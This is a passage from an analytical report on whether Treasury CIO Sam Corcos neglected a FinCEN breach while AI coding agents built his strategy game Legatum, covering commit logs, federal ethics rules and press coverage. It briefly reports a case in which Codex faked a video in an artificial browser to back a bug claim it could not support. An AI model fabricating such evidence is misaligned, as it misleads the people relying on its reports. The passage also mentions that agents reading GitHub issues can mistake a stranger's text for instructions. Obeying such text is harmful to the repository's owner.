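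The figure is more useful as a clue to where the change came from. An agent working only from win rates would have tried to weaken Egypt, or left it alone and helped Rome. Corcos's complaint was about fun, so the agents probably would not have made this change on their own that night, at least in that form. If so, it is a small exception to what Corcos told Tabarrok.

#### When he gave the instruction

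An instruction can come hours before the resulting merge, so the merge does not show when Corcos was paying attention. The dates do narrow down when he approved the design. Koebler's article described the finished update at 7:05 a.m. on Wednesday, and he wrote that it went out while FinCEN's warning was on display. Dellinger dates the approvals to Wednesday. If that date is in Washington time, Corcos approved the design between midnight and 7:05 a.m. If it is in UTC, he could have approved it as early as 7 p.m. on Tuesday.

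Corcos therefore worked on the Chariot Archer in the evening, at night or early in the morning, around the time of the notice or later. The remark about the "lame" unit could be older, because neither reporter gives an hour for it. But the approvals alone show that he was working on the game within about seven hours of 12:17 a.m., when he told Tabarrok that the computers were doing it on their own.

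These hours help his case a little, because a person can approve a game design at one in the morning, outside a normal working day, without neglecting their job. They help less if his responsibilities required him to be on call that night because of the breach.

#### How far to trust the page

An agent probably wrote the description on pull request 142, since agents did most of the project's work. If so, the approvals are Claude's account of what its user decided. Agents sometimes make things up. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, a long essay on working with these tools, a programmer describes asking Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named one and produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. The programmer repeated the test by hand and found that the video had been faked in an artificial browser environment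 built for the purpose.

Something similar is possible here but not very likely. Codex was under pressure to prove a theory it could not support, while Claude only had to copy a message from its own session. The lower-case "egypt" also looks like something a person typed in a hurry. It is reasonable to accept the quotation as genuine and the four approvals as probably genuine.

Koebler and Dellinger both relied on this page for their clearest evidence, so their articles together document only one case. Koebler writes that several recent updates quoted Corcos on how he felt about the game, but he quotes only this one.

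### From changes to hours

A log of changes can be used to estimate how much time a person spent working only if the person named on each change made it, the recorded time is when they worked, and each change took a roughly known amount of effort. These assumptions never held perfectly for human programmers, and all three can fail at once when agents make the changes.

Readers easily credit an owner with his agents' work, as Landymore did. He wrote that Corcos, "apparently still having plenty of time on his hands", was replying individually to angry posts on the project's page, but noted in the same sentence that Corcos had automated the task with AI. If the replies were automatic, they don't show that Corcos had time to spare.

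The link between effort and output is weaker still when agents run in loops. Corcos's "iterative loops" are probably the kind that Ronacher (2026), a programmer, describes in *The Coming Loop*, where a controlling program checks whether the job is finished each time the model stops. If it isn't, the program can send the model another message, start a fresh session or pass the task to a different machine. Ronacher quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying that he no longer prompts Claude because he has loops that do so, and that his job is "to write loops."

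With such a setup, one sentence from Corcos could lead to a dozen merges. The late-night sound work may be an example. Koebler found the phrase "production value" in the commit that added the new music and battle sounds. Novaknown lists separate pull requests for the Aztec music and for the cries of falling soldiers. Corcos might have asked for each of these, or he might equally have told the agents to raise the game's production value and left the details to them.

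Someone also has to build the loops, and the later log does not include that time. Corcos could have spent whole weekends on them before the release and almost no time afterwards. In that case, his reply to Tabarrok would be accurate about the week of the breach but misleading about the project as a whole.

Merges are not good evidence of attention either, since agents can merge their own work. *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* describes a system its writer built at work that turns customers' support tickets into pull requests, with people reviewing every fix. But it also reports that a workflow with heavy automated testing and no human review gave better quality than any review-based workflow the writer had seen. The 174 merges in *Legatum* could have come from either kind of workflow, and the press accounts do not establish which one Corcos used.

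The table below shows how the total time Corcos would have spent depends on the minutes he gave each merged change, assuming every change took him equally long. The numbers of merges come from the log, but the minutes are assumptions chosen to show the range.

| Attention per change | 114 merges, November 22–24 | 60 merges, November 25–26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 0 hours |
| 1 minute | 1.9 hours | 1 hour |
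| 5 minutes | 9.5 hours | 5 hours |
| 15 minutes | 28.5 hours | 15 hours |
| 30 minutes | 57 hours | 30 hours |

Corcos could hardly have spent thirty minutes on each change, since that would have left him no time to sleep. At fifteen minutes each, the changes would have taken 28 hours over two and a half days, which is most of a person's waking time, and Rampell's charge would be more or less right. At one minute each, they would have taken less than two hours. The log is compatible with both the fifteen-minute and one-minute figures. The time he spent would also have varied, with perhaps half an hour on a unit that interested him and none on a corrected tooltip.

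The lowest figures may be too low, because people who care about a piece of software tend to keep looking at it. Ronacher writes that he has had little success with loops for code he deeply cares about, partly because he wants to understand what he releases. Corcos may not have cared much about the code, but his remark about Egypt suggests that he cared about the game. Playing it would take far longer than instructing the agents, since one match lasts three to six hours, and the commit history wouldn't show that time.

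The same is true of most instructions. A message to Claude becomes public only if an agent copies it into a commit or a pull request. The quoted remarks therefore show that Corcos stepped in at least once or twice, but he may have done so far more often.

### How 404 Media and Gizmodo read the log

Koebler, writing for 404 Media, concluded from the quotations that Corcos was "actively involved in its development". He argued that Claude was acting on direct feedback rather than running unattended. That is a good reason to think Corcos took part in the work, but a weaker reason to write that he himself "has been actively pushing" music and tooltips, because the feedback Koebler quotes is about neither.

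Koebler also blamed "shoddy or lazy prompting" for the way Corcos's comments became public. This fits poorly with the larger complaint, because someone who writes careless prompts and leaves the rest to Claude spends less time on the game than someone who writes careful specifications.

Dellinger, whose article appeared about eight hours later, was more cautious. He wrote that Corcos appeared to have been busy with other projects, "or at least his AI agents have been". He acknowledged that the agents might be running on Corcos's own computer, in his own time and without his input, but used the Chariot Archer to argue that Corcos was paying "some attention", which is about as much as the evidence shows.

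Dellinger also suggested, less convincingly, that Corcos's attention could not be wholly on the game, because otherwise he would probably have deleted a post accusing him of "vibecoding instead of doing his job". But Corcos may have left the post up because he had not seen it, did not mind it or thought deleting it would look worse. Leaving it up, like activity on the page, is therefore weak evidence of how many hours he spent on the game.

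GamesRadar+ wrote that the breach had not stopped Corcos from "finding the time" to continue, and cited "dozens upon dozens" of updates in a few days. That count is correct, but it mostly reflects how many agents Corcos was running and how small their tasks were. If he had told them to combine their work into larger pull requests, the same changes would have taken far fewer merges, and the story would have looked less dramatic.

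### What would measure his hours

The most direct evidence would be the transcripts of his sessions with Claude and Codex. Coding agents normally save these with a time for each message. An investigator could use the times of the messages Corcos typed to estimate how long each sitting lasted. The loops make this harder because a controlling program can also send messages that look like a user's. The transcripts also wouldn't show any time he spent playing the game or thinking about it.

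GitHub may have data showing whether a person merged the sixty changes by hand in a web browser or a program did so with an access key. The project's match records are less likely to help because they don't include player names. Bills for the AI models would be a poor guide because they rise with the amount of text the agents read and write, whether or not anyone is watching.

None of this would show what Corcos did about the FinCEN breach. An investigator would need his official calendar, his messages to the cybersecurity staff and the attendance lists for meetings about the breach, starting from the day the Treasury learned of the intruders. Some of these are government records that journalists could request under the Freedom of Information Act. The transcripts are probably on his own machines or in his personal accounts, and he could publish them at any time.

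## What did his job and the federal rules require of him?

Corcos's job made him accountable for the security of FinCEN's computers and gave him authority over the response to the breach, but it did not require him to do the technical work himself. Federal ethics rules let an official make a computer game on his own time with his own equipment. Whether his game, *Legatum*, stayed within those rules depends on when he worked on it and who paid for the AI agents.

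### The CIO's authority in a breach

*Treasury Directive 85-03* (2009) sets out what the CIO may do in a breach. It makes the CIO the "overall Departmental authority for the secure operation of Department IT resources", and it covers systems at headquarters and at bureaus such as FinCEN. Raw Story's *'Should be fired'* (2026), published the morning after FinCEN's notice, links to the directive as the source of Corcos's authority.

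The CIO may act on an actual, suspected or threatened incident, so Corcos's authority began when someone at the Treasury first had reason to suspect an intruder, rather than with the public notice on November 24. Nobody has disclosed when that was.

Before acting, however, the CIO must coordinate with the bureau's managers and the department's security officials, and must brief the bureau on the threat. He consults them when judging how serious the incident is and deciding what to do. The bureau's executives and technology managers must then help carry out the agreed plan.

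The directive covers decisions like taking some of FinCEN's systems offline, which can protect data but can also stop banks from filing reports. FinCEN announced that decision without saying who made it. Corcos may have made it after talking to FinCEN's managers, or they may have made it and told him.

### Who does the work

The main law on the security of federal computers is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). It puts responsibility first on the head of each agency, which at the Treasury is Secretary Scott Bessent. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* section, he must give the CIO the authority to ensure that the department complies. The CIO appoints a senior information security officer to carry out the CIO's responsibilities under the section.

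That officer must have professional training and experience, and information security must be the officer's primary duty. The section sets neither condition for the CIO. Congress seems to have expected CIOs to have many other duties, and to have wanted someone under them whose main job was security.

At the Treasury, that person was Edward Borrego, at least in June 2026, when the department's leadership page listed him, on an acting basis, as both associate CIO for cybersecurity operations and senior accountable information security officer. Novaknown describes the page in November as if two people held those jobs. That may have been true by then, but the Treasury has also treated the work as one job. The listings site GenZJobs carries what appears to be a Treasury recruitment notice for an associate CIO who also serves as chief information security officer. Under the notice, that person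 is "fully responsible for accomplishing the cybersecurity program objectives", including making sure that the bureaus comply.

On paper, then, the security officer was the natural person to run the department's side of the response from hour to hour. But GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found that 13 of the 24 agencies it reviewed had not fully defined the security officer's role under the 2014 law. Some had given the officer no part in ensuring that incident response procedures existed. These findings cover the government in general and do not show how the Treasury divided the work in November 2026.

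FinCEN had its own technology staff. Under *Treasury Order 102-10* (2019), each bureau's CIO carries out security duties as the department's CIO directs, but reports to the bureau's own leaders on planning, developing and operating its systems. Corcos could therefore direct FinCEN's CIO on security, while FinCEN's leadership oversaw the running of BSA E-Filing. Koebler's article calls Corcos "the man responsible for protecting" FinCEN, which fairly describes who was accountable but leaves out the bureau staff who worked most directly with its systems.

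Outside agencies do part of the work in a serious breach, but the Treasury remains responsible for its own systems. Under a 2016 presidential directive, according to the law firm Carlton Fields, the FBI leads the criminal investigation and collects evidence, while the Department of Homeland Security leads the technical help to the victim. CISA, part of Homeland Security, now provides that help. The U.S. Code's *Federal information security incident center* section requires a central office to give agencies "timely technical assistance", including guidance on detecting and handling intrusions. Homeland Security can also issue emergency directives that agencies must follow.

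FISMA also requires the Treasury to notify the central incident office of a breach and, as appropriate, law enforcement and inspectors general. The Treasury must notify Congress of a "major" incident within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that it is major. FinCEN did not say in its notice whether this breach was major. If the Treasury had grounds by November 24 to conclude that it was, it had to notify Congress by December 1 at the latest.

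### What being accountable involved

A CIO can be accountable for a breach response without sitting at a computer. He has to make sure capable people are working on the problem, stay reachable, take their briefings and make the decisions they can't. Depending on the breach, that might mean two phone calls in an evening or several nights without sleep. Neither FISMA nor the Treasury's directive sets a number of hours, and the directive has no clause on who acts if the CIO is unavailable.

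Corcos may therefore have met his obligations during the week of the breach while still finding time for *Legatum*, or neglected them for reasons unrelated to the game, especially since he had taken on posts at another agency. The relevant facts are when FinCEN's staff or Borrego first briefed him, what they asked him to decide and how quickly he answered. Raw Story says he had authority to respond but doesn't report how he used it.

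Corcos's work before the breach may matter more than how he spent his evenings during it. *Treasury Directive 85-01* (2008) puts the CIO in charge of security requirements for the whole department. FISMA requires agencies to assess risks regularly, have a process for fixing known weaknesses, and test every system in their inventory at least once a year. The CIO must also report to the agency head each year on how well the program works, including progress on repairs.

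Corcos had been CIO for about 18 months when FinCEN announced the breach, so at least one full round of testing should have taken place while he held the job. If the tests missed an obvious flaw, or found one that nobody fixed, that would support the critics' case much more than anything in the game's log. His record would look better if the intruders used a flaw that no one could reasonably have known about.

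The public may eventually learn which it was. In its annual security report to Congress, each agency must describe the risk assessments that preceded every major incident, whether the affected systems met security requirements at the time, and how the agency detected and responded to the attack. It must put as much of this as practicable in an unclassified version. But if the Treasury did not class the FinCEN breach as major, the law requires much less detail.

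### Official time

Federal ethics rules require most executive-branch employees to use official time "in an honest effort to perform official duties" (Federal Register, 2024). Employees outside the government's leave system, including some presidential appointees, must devote an honest effort and "a reasonable proportion of their time" to those duties.

Someone under the first standard has working hours and takes leave to do something else during them. The second standard sets no working hours, so a person under it could spend a weekday afternoon on a hobby without recording it, as long as the job got a reasonable share of their time overall.

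The published accounts do not establish which standard applied to Corcos. In May 2025, Nextgov's *Treasury's acting CIO to depart* (2025) reported that the Treasury was likely to fill the CIO post with a political appointee. The government's personnel office had recommended in February that agencies open CIO jobs reserved for career staff to such appointees. But not all political appointees are presidential appointees. Officials of Corcos's rank, deputy assistant secretary, usually belong to the Senior Executive Service, the government's corps of top managers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *5 CFR 630 Absence and Leave* provides annual leave for members of the service and deals separately with the exclusion of presidential appointees. The first standard is therefore more likely to have applied to him.

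If so, his leave record matters. November 25, the Wednesday before Thanksgiving, was an ordinary federal working day, though many people take it off. Agents were still merging changes to *Legatum* that afternoon. If Corcos had taken the day as leave, the time rule would have allowed him to spend all of it on the game, although taking leave the day after announcing a breach would have raised other questions.

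The rule also governs a person's time, not his software's activity, so an agent that runs on a home computer while its owner sits in a meeting uses none of the owner's official time.

### Treasury equipment and accounts

Federal employees may use government property only for authorized purposes. Property includes computers and also any "right or other intangible interest" that the government buys, which would cover a paid account with an AI company. One of the official examples is close to this case. An employee of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission has an office computer with access to a commercial service for investors, but may not use the service to research personal investments, even though the government has already paid for it.

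Agencies can authorize some personal use of their equipment. The Treasury Department's *Personal Use of Government Information Technology Resources* (2005) lets staff use Treasury equipment for private purposes in "non-duty time" if the use costs the government almost nothing and does not interfere with their work. Its examples of acceptable costs include a few photocopies and an occasional short phone call. The policy does not allow employees to load personal software onto Treasury machines.

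It defines non-duty time as "times when the employee is not otherwise expected to be addressing official business". For most staff that means lunch, evenings and weekends, but an evening might not count for a CIO whose department has just found intruders.

The Treasury replaced this policy in 2012. The IRS's staff manual *Personal Use of Government Furnished Information Technology Equipment and Resources* (2024) describes the newer policy in much the same terms, including the limit on expense. The Treasury Department's *Specific Guidance*, which was on its website in June 2026, lists "downloading, copying, and/or playing of computer video games" as a misuse of government equipment. It does not mention making a game, but anyone building *Legatum* on a Treasury laptop would have to copy its files and would presumably play it to test it.

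How strictly this guidance bound Corcos is less clear, because it is a model that each office may adapt. The IRS chose strict rules. Its manual bans online games and unauthorized software on IRS equipment even outside working hours, but it covers IRS staff and contractors, not officials at Treasury headquarters. The 2005 policy made the CIO's office responsible for adding to the rules and helping bureaus apply them, so Corcos could be expected to know them.

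### How the rules apply to *Legatum*

#### His own account and computer, outside working hours

The property rules do not apply if Corcos paid for the agents and ran them on his own machine. The rule on official time normally doesn't apply in the evening or at weekends. The approvals for the Chariot Archer came outside office hours, either on the night of the breach notice or early the next morning.

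The ethics rules forbid an outside activity, even a hobby, if a law or agency regulation prohibits it or if it would force the official to withdraw from matters central to the job. A free strategy game is unlikely to force such a withdrawal. Employees must also get prior approval where their agency requires it, and may not use their office to suggest that the government endorses a private project. The game's readme does not mention the Treasury, which helps Corcos on the question of endorsement.

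The remaining objection is that he was needed to work on the breach that night. That would be a complaint about how he did his job, and it would be just as serious if he had spent the evening at the cinema.

#### His own account and computer, during working hours

How much of his own attention the game took matters here. Reading proposals and writing instructions would take official time unless he was on leave. A one-minute reply from his own phone is hard to distinguish from texting a friend, but three hours of game design in the middle of the day would be hard to call an honest effort to do his job.

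If he was outside the leave system, even those three hours might be acceptable in a quiet week when he had worked through the weekend, but they would be harder to defend on the day after the breach notice.

#### A Treasury account or machine

The property rule applies at any hour, so the late hour would not be a defense. If Corcos used a Treasury computer, he would have to explain the game files and any personal software on it. If he used a Treasury-paid AI account on his own computer, the questions would be whether the Treasury allowed personal use of the account and what it cost.

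How the Treasury paid for the agents could matter. If it paid for each unit of text they read and wrote, every change to the game would have added to the bill. If it paid a flat fee and Corcos used spare capacity, he could argue that the game cost taxpayers nothing extra. The investment service example suggests that this argument might fail, because the employee in it is not allowed to use a service that the agency already has.

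He might also have had permission. Under one example in the ethics rules, the Justice Department may let one of its lawyers use an office computer to write a paper for a professional association. The Treasury could conceivably let its CIO learn how coding agents behave by building something harmless with them. It would have to authorize the exercise, though, and using a personal GitHub account for it would be strange.

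Penalties for misuse range from losing access to equipment to dismissal, and an employee may also have to repay the cost or face criminal penalties. Corcos's critics have not shown that he misused anything. The case for misuse depends on how the game was paid for or what equipment was used, which they have asked about but not established.

### Who paid for the AI?

In a second post on X on the night of the notice, Rampell wrote that if she had subpoena power, she would want to know who was paying for Corcos's "Claude credits", meaning his paid use of the model. "Is it US taxpayers, via Treasury?" she asked. She gives no evidence in the post, as Raw Story quotes it, that the Treasury paid. Raw Story, writing late the next morning, reported no answer from Corcos or the department.

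Corcos plausibly paid for the AI model himself. He kept the project under his personal GitHub account, and he had valued his stake in Levels at more than $25 million, so he could easily have afforded the bill. But a personal GitHub account does not show who paid for the model, and wealthy officials sometimes use whatever account is already open.

The log also lacks a reliable figure for the cost. Calculating one would require knowing how much text the agents processed, the prices of the models and the terms of the account. In METR's card-game test, an older Claude model used about $20 of computing on a simple text version of *Slay the Spire*. *Legatum* is a larger project, so scaling up that figure would be guesswork.

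Even a low figure could matter if the Treasury paid by usage. If each of the 174 merged changes cost one dollar, the total would be $174, which is trivial for a federal department but much more than the cost of a few photocopies. If the Treasury paid a flat subscription, the same work might have cost nothing extra.

Rampell asked only about Claude, but Corcos also used OpenAI's Codex, and most of the art came through ChatGPT. A full answer would have to cover the accounts with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If he paid for them himself, a few invoices could show it, but they would not show which computer he used. The Treasury should have billing records if it paid. Its guidance warns staff that they have no right to privacy on government equipment and that data there may be open to requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

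## What did the critics say, and how did the project answer them?

Critics accused Corcos of neglecting the breach and questioned who paid for his AI. They also accused him of holding his staff to a standard he did not meet, and of letting the game continue in public at the worst possible time. One critic wanted him fired. Others complained on the game's GitHub page, where an AI moderator closed at least one complaint within seconds.

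### How the story spread

Rampell's coverage of the outage led her to the game. She had been posting about the failure of batch filing since about Friday, November 20, and bank compliance staff told her they could not file suspicious activity reports, according to Raw Story. She posted about Corcos on the social network Bluesky at 9:35 p.m. Washington time on Tuesday, November 24. *Treasury CIO Sam Corcos is vibe coding a Civ rip-off* (Toon, 2026), an article for the cryptocurrency news site Protos, reproduces the post and its time. The same text appeared on X about two minutes later.

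Corcos was answering critics on X early on Wednesday. The identification numbers of two of his replies date them to 12:04 and 12:17 a.m. At 7:01 a.m. Jack Farley, a financial journalist and podcast host, joked that people had been promised productivity but never told what type. 404 Media published its article four minutes later, when Rampell's post had already been public all night. Raw Story nevertheless wrote that 404 Media "revealed" the affair on Wednesday.

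Koebler's article for 404 Media still added a lot. He read the change log, found Corcos's instruction about Egypt's chariot archers and asked the Treasury for comment. The department did not respond, according to Raw Story's *Trump official caught vibe coding 'Civilization' game clone* (2026). Among the other writers, Dellinger found the four design approvals, Novaknown counted the merged changes, and Toon played the game. Toon also asked Corcos how he was addressing the Treasury's problems and how much time he had personally put into the game, but Corcos had not replied when Toon's article appeared on Wednesday afternoon.

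Raw Story's first article and Landymore's piece for the technology site Futurism mostly retold 404 Media's article. Novaknown had looked at the repository, but it took the chariot archer quotation from The Outpost, which had taken it from 404 Media. The quotation's appearance in five places is therefore only one piece of evidence.

Some reports overstated details. Raw Story wrote that Corcos gave the instruction about Egypt after the breach, but Koebler had said only that the resulting update came after it. Landymore wrote that Corcos released updates "during and after the hack", although FinCEN has not dated the intrusion. A day after FinCEN posted its notice, Toon wrote that nobody at the Treasury had commented on the outage.

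Headlines went further than the articles under them. Borja's, which stated Rampell's "three days" as fact, had company:

| Article | What the headline or subheading claims | What the article supports |
|---|---|---|
| Landymore, Futurism | Corcos is "too busy" with the game to address the hack | A list of updates to the game, with nothing on what he did about the breach |
| Dellinger, Gizmodo | "Your taxpayer tokens at work" | The agents may have been his own, running on his own computer |
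| Raw Story, November 25 | He "should be fired", and his hobby is "exposed" | One podcast host wants him fired; Corcos had published the project himself |
| Raw Story, November 27 | An "absolutely terrifying" mindset runs Treasury technology | Two commentators fear vibe coding in critical systems but give no Treasury example |

The "should be fired" article also mistakenly used a photograph of the British Treasury in London. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Treasury Tech Chief Faces Scrutiny for Vibecoding a Video Game* (2026) had the most careful presentation, with a subheading noting that records do not show how much time Corcos spent on the game during official hours.

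Toon contradicts himself on this point. He first writes that Corcos used his time on the game "rather than working to fix the issue", but later writes that it is unclear what Corcos is doing about the outage. In his review of the game, he found the play wonky, the music annoying and the text full of phrases typical of Claude, and concluded that Corcos was "probably" telling the truth about not splitting his time. Novaknown thought the game was "pretty good". Neither opinion is much evidence of how many hours Corcos spent on it, since agents can produce good work without supervision and people can spend weeks on something bad.

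### The "daily standup"

About two weeks before the breach notice, Corcos had publicly defended requiring federal workers to report daily on their work. On November 9, *GSA brings back daily work reports, with threat of disciplinary action* (Robles, 2026) described a new rule requiring staff of Technology Transformation Services, the General Services Administration's digital unit, to report by 6 p.m. each day what they had accomplished, what they were working on next and what stood in their way. About two hours later, Corcos wrote on X that asking employees about their current work was reasonable, and that private companies call it a "daily standup".

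The rule applied to Corcos's own staff, if he was still acting director, as he had been in September. Raw Story reports that he gave the order himself, and its *DOGE holdover threatens 'adverse action' against federal workers in email order* (2026) presents it as the revival of one of DOGE's most criticized policies. Novaknown says only that he backed it. Landymore calls Corcos's post a defense of DOGE "once again" making demands of federal workers, which is too broad, because the rule covered one unit of one agency.

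Corcos's comparison with the private sector made the rule sound friendlier than it was. In a software team's standup, a short meeting, each person, often including the leader, tells the others what they did, what they will do next and what is holding them up. A written report to management covers the same things, but the information goes only to management, and staff provide it under threat of discipline.

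His critics' comparison also has problems. The rule requires people to report what they did at work and does not forbid hobbies, so one of his staff could have built a strategy game every night and still complied. The reports go to a manager, and Corcos may have been briefing Bessent several times a day. No public evidence shows that he refused to tell his superiors what he was doing.

The charge of inconsistency is stronger when it concerns openness rather than hours. Corcos publicly explained how the game was being made, but in the reply quoted by the press he did not say what he was doing about FinCEN, and he had not answered Toon's question about it. An investigation limits what an official can disclose, but it would hardly have prevented him from saying that he was in regular meetings with FinCEN's staff, which is less detail than his own employees had to give every evening.

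### Judgment during a crisis

Dellinger concedes that the agents may have been working alone, on Corcos's own computer and time, but writes that it "certainly doesn't look great" for the page to keep updating while an important part of the financial crime reporting system is disrupted. This criticism would apply even if Corcos had spent no time on the game.

Appearances mattered because the Treasury was asking others to put up with inconvenience. Large filers had lost their normal way of sending suspicious activity reports. Institutions filed about 4.7 million of these reports in fiscal 2024, or roughly 12,900 a day, according to Novaknown. A bank employee entering reports by hand could reasonably resent seeing the CIO's account publish new battle sounds for the game.

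Corcos's best reply is that critics are blaming him for other people's misreading. People wouldn't blame an official whose novel came out during a crisis, because they understand that it was written earlier. Work by AI agents is newer and easier to misunderstand, and Corcos did try to explain it.

Unlike a novel already in the shops, though, the agents were easy to stop. Corcos could have paused them with a message or two, or had them work in a private copy and published the results after the crisis. He knew by 12:04 a.m. on Wednesday that people had noticed, yet the agents kept merging changes until at least early Thursday. Stopping might have looked like an admission, and perhaps he thought the fuss would pass. Letting them continue was still a poor decision, though a fairly small one. The only evidence that it damaged confidence in the Treasury is the online reaction itself, and no bank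 or agency has said publicly that it trusts the department less because of the game.

By the end of the week Rampell was making a similar argument. On her video program, Raw Story reports, she said Corcos "should at least maintain the appearance of being focused" on the breach, a milder criticism than the one in her original post. She also anticipated the defense that he could walk and chew gum at the same time, saying that it presumes "that you care about walking". That was a guess about his motives, which cannot be determined from the game's log.

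Her co-host, Jonathan Last, said Corcos was "not an actual tech guy" and had a degree in economics. Corcos had run a health technology company, and the law requires professional security training for the officer below him, not for the CIO. Rampell exaggerated when she said he "has like 10 other jobs" in the administration; published reports show three besides the Treasury post. But the number of official jobs he holds is probably a better reason to worry about his attention than a game built mostly by AI agents.

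Last said he would normally support anyone making a *Civilization* clone. He worried that people who run critical systems might treat them as casually as a hobby. That concern is sensible, but a free game is about the safest place to be casual, and neither host cited any vibe-coded software at FinCEN.

Two earlier episodes made Corcos easier to criticize. In one, at the 2026 National Cyber Innovation Forum in September, he boasted that the Treasury was hiring 300 new engineers and called it "transformational". Toon contrasts this with the outage. The contrast is embarrassing but proves little, because new recruits could hardly have replaced old systems in two months.

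The other episode bears more directly on his judgment. Also in September, according to Raw Story's summary, Politico reported that Bessent had removed Corcos from AI policy work for holding unauthorized meetings with OpenAI and Anthropic. A Treasury spokesperson said then that Corcos still gave policy guidance in his area of expertise. If Politico was right, his boss had already found him careless about how his dealings with AI companies would look. Two months later, he was publicly building a game with those companies' products. But the meetings had nothing to do with FinCEN's security, and he remained CIO.

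### The call for his dismissal

Demetri Kofinas, a financial analyst and podcast host, called for Corcos's dismissal on X at about 7:30 on Wednesday morning. "This is beyond ridiculous," he wrote, adding that no employer should ever hire Corcos again. Raw Story based its headline on the post. Kofinas gave no further argument. He posted within half an hour of 404 Media's article, before anyone outside the government could have known how Corcos was handling the breach.

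A better argument for replacing Corcos is that a CIO has to order other people to take security seriously, even when that disrupts their own work, and an official who has become a joke may find that harder. On this view, the Treasury could replace him without first proving that he neglected anything.

But removing Corcos would have left the department without the person accountable for its security in the middle of an investigation. According to Novaknown, several of the officials under him, including the chief information security officer, were already serving in an acting capacity, so his replacement might well have been temporary too. The dispute over the game is a weak reason for that disruption. Evidence that he ignored a warning about FinCEN's systems, or could not be reached when its staff needed a decision, would justify it.

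### Complaints on the game's page

Critics soon complained on GitHub. Issue 147 was titled "Treasury CIO is too busy vibecoding instead of doing his job". GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so it must have been opened soon after pull request 142, for the Chariot Archer. It was still up when Dellinger wrote on Wednesday afternoon. Issue 165 was a proposal that Corcos delete the game.

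The reply that closed issue 165 said the tracker was for bugs and ideas about *Legatum*. Novaknown reports that it was signed "Generated by Claude Code", as were Corcos's other replies on the page. In an article dated November 27, Landymore says the reply appeared "this morning" and that Corcos was also hiding such posts. Closing an issue removes it from the open list but leaves it readable.

By then the project had an AI moderator. Novaknown reports that the moderator was closing posts it judged off-topic, and that it closed issue 261, "Cyber security breach and E-Filing shutdown", 14 seconds after someone filed it. If Landymore's date is right, an agent probably also went back through the older complaints, because issue 165 had been open much longer.

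The published accounts don't describe the moderator's instructions, but such tools usually follow a simple routine. When someone opens an issue, GitHub notifies a program, which sends the title and text to a language model along with a rule about what belongs on the page. The model returns a decision and perhaps a short reply, which the program posts before closing the issue. All of this can happen within fourteen seconds, but Corcos could hardly have read the complaint and approved an answer in that time, so the moderator almost certainly had permission to act without his approval.

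Somebody had to grant that permission, and Corcos owns the repository, so he probably either asked for a moderator or accepted an agent's suggestion of one. That would be another decision he made about the game within two days of FinCEN's notice, though it could have taken him a minute or less.

Keeping a bug tracker on topic helps players who want to report a fault, because they need to see whether someone else has reported it, and dozens of angry posts get in the way. The problem is worse if agents read the issues to find work, because a language model can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction from its user. Whoever wrote "Delete this repo" was presumably being sarcastic, but an owner whose agents can change the project has a practical reason to filter posts like that.

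Corcos also kept the page under his personal account, not as an official channel, and closing a post there did not stop anyone from writing to the Treasury or Congress. The signature at least made clear that a machine had written the reply.

The objection is that members of the public asked a senior official about a public emergency and got a form letter from his software. Rampell complained on her program that he had closed issues about the hack as off-topic. Strictly speaking, they were off-topic, and the ones the press quoted were protests with no information that investigators could have used. But a moderator this fast would presumably have closed a useful tip too. It might also misjudge a real complaint about the game's security, such as one about the match records that the browser version sends back, because the complaint would use many of the same words as the posts about the hack.

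Corcos could have met both concerns by writing a notice himself at the top of the page, saying that he would not discuss the breach there and telling people where to take their questions. The moderator could then have labeled doubtful posts and left them for him to close. Filtering the tracker was reasonable, but leaving the answers entirely to Claude was tactless and gave reporters a second story about the game.

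### Official responses

As of December 5, 2026, news coverage of Corcos and the game included no Treasury statement about the game. FinCEN and its spokesperson had discussed only the breach and the disruption to filing. Dellinger, Toon, Landymore and Raw Story, writing between November 25 and 27, mention no questions from members of Congress and no inquiry by an inspector general, a department's independent watchdog. Either could have begun without an announcement, especially over the Thanksgiving holiday.

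The same articles quote nobody defending Corcos except Corcos. The most useful points in his favor came from critics: Dellinger made a concession about the agents, Last approved of the hobby, and Toon suspected that Corcos had put very little effort into the game.
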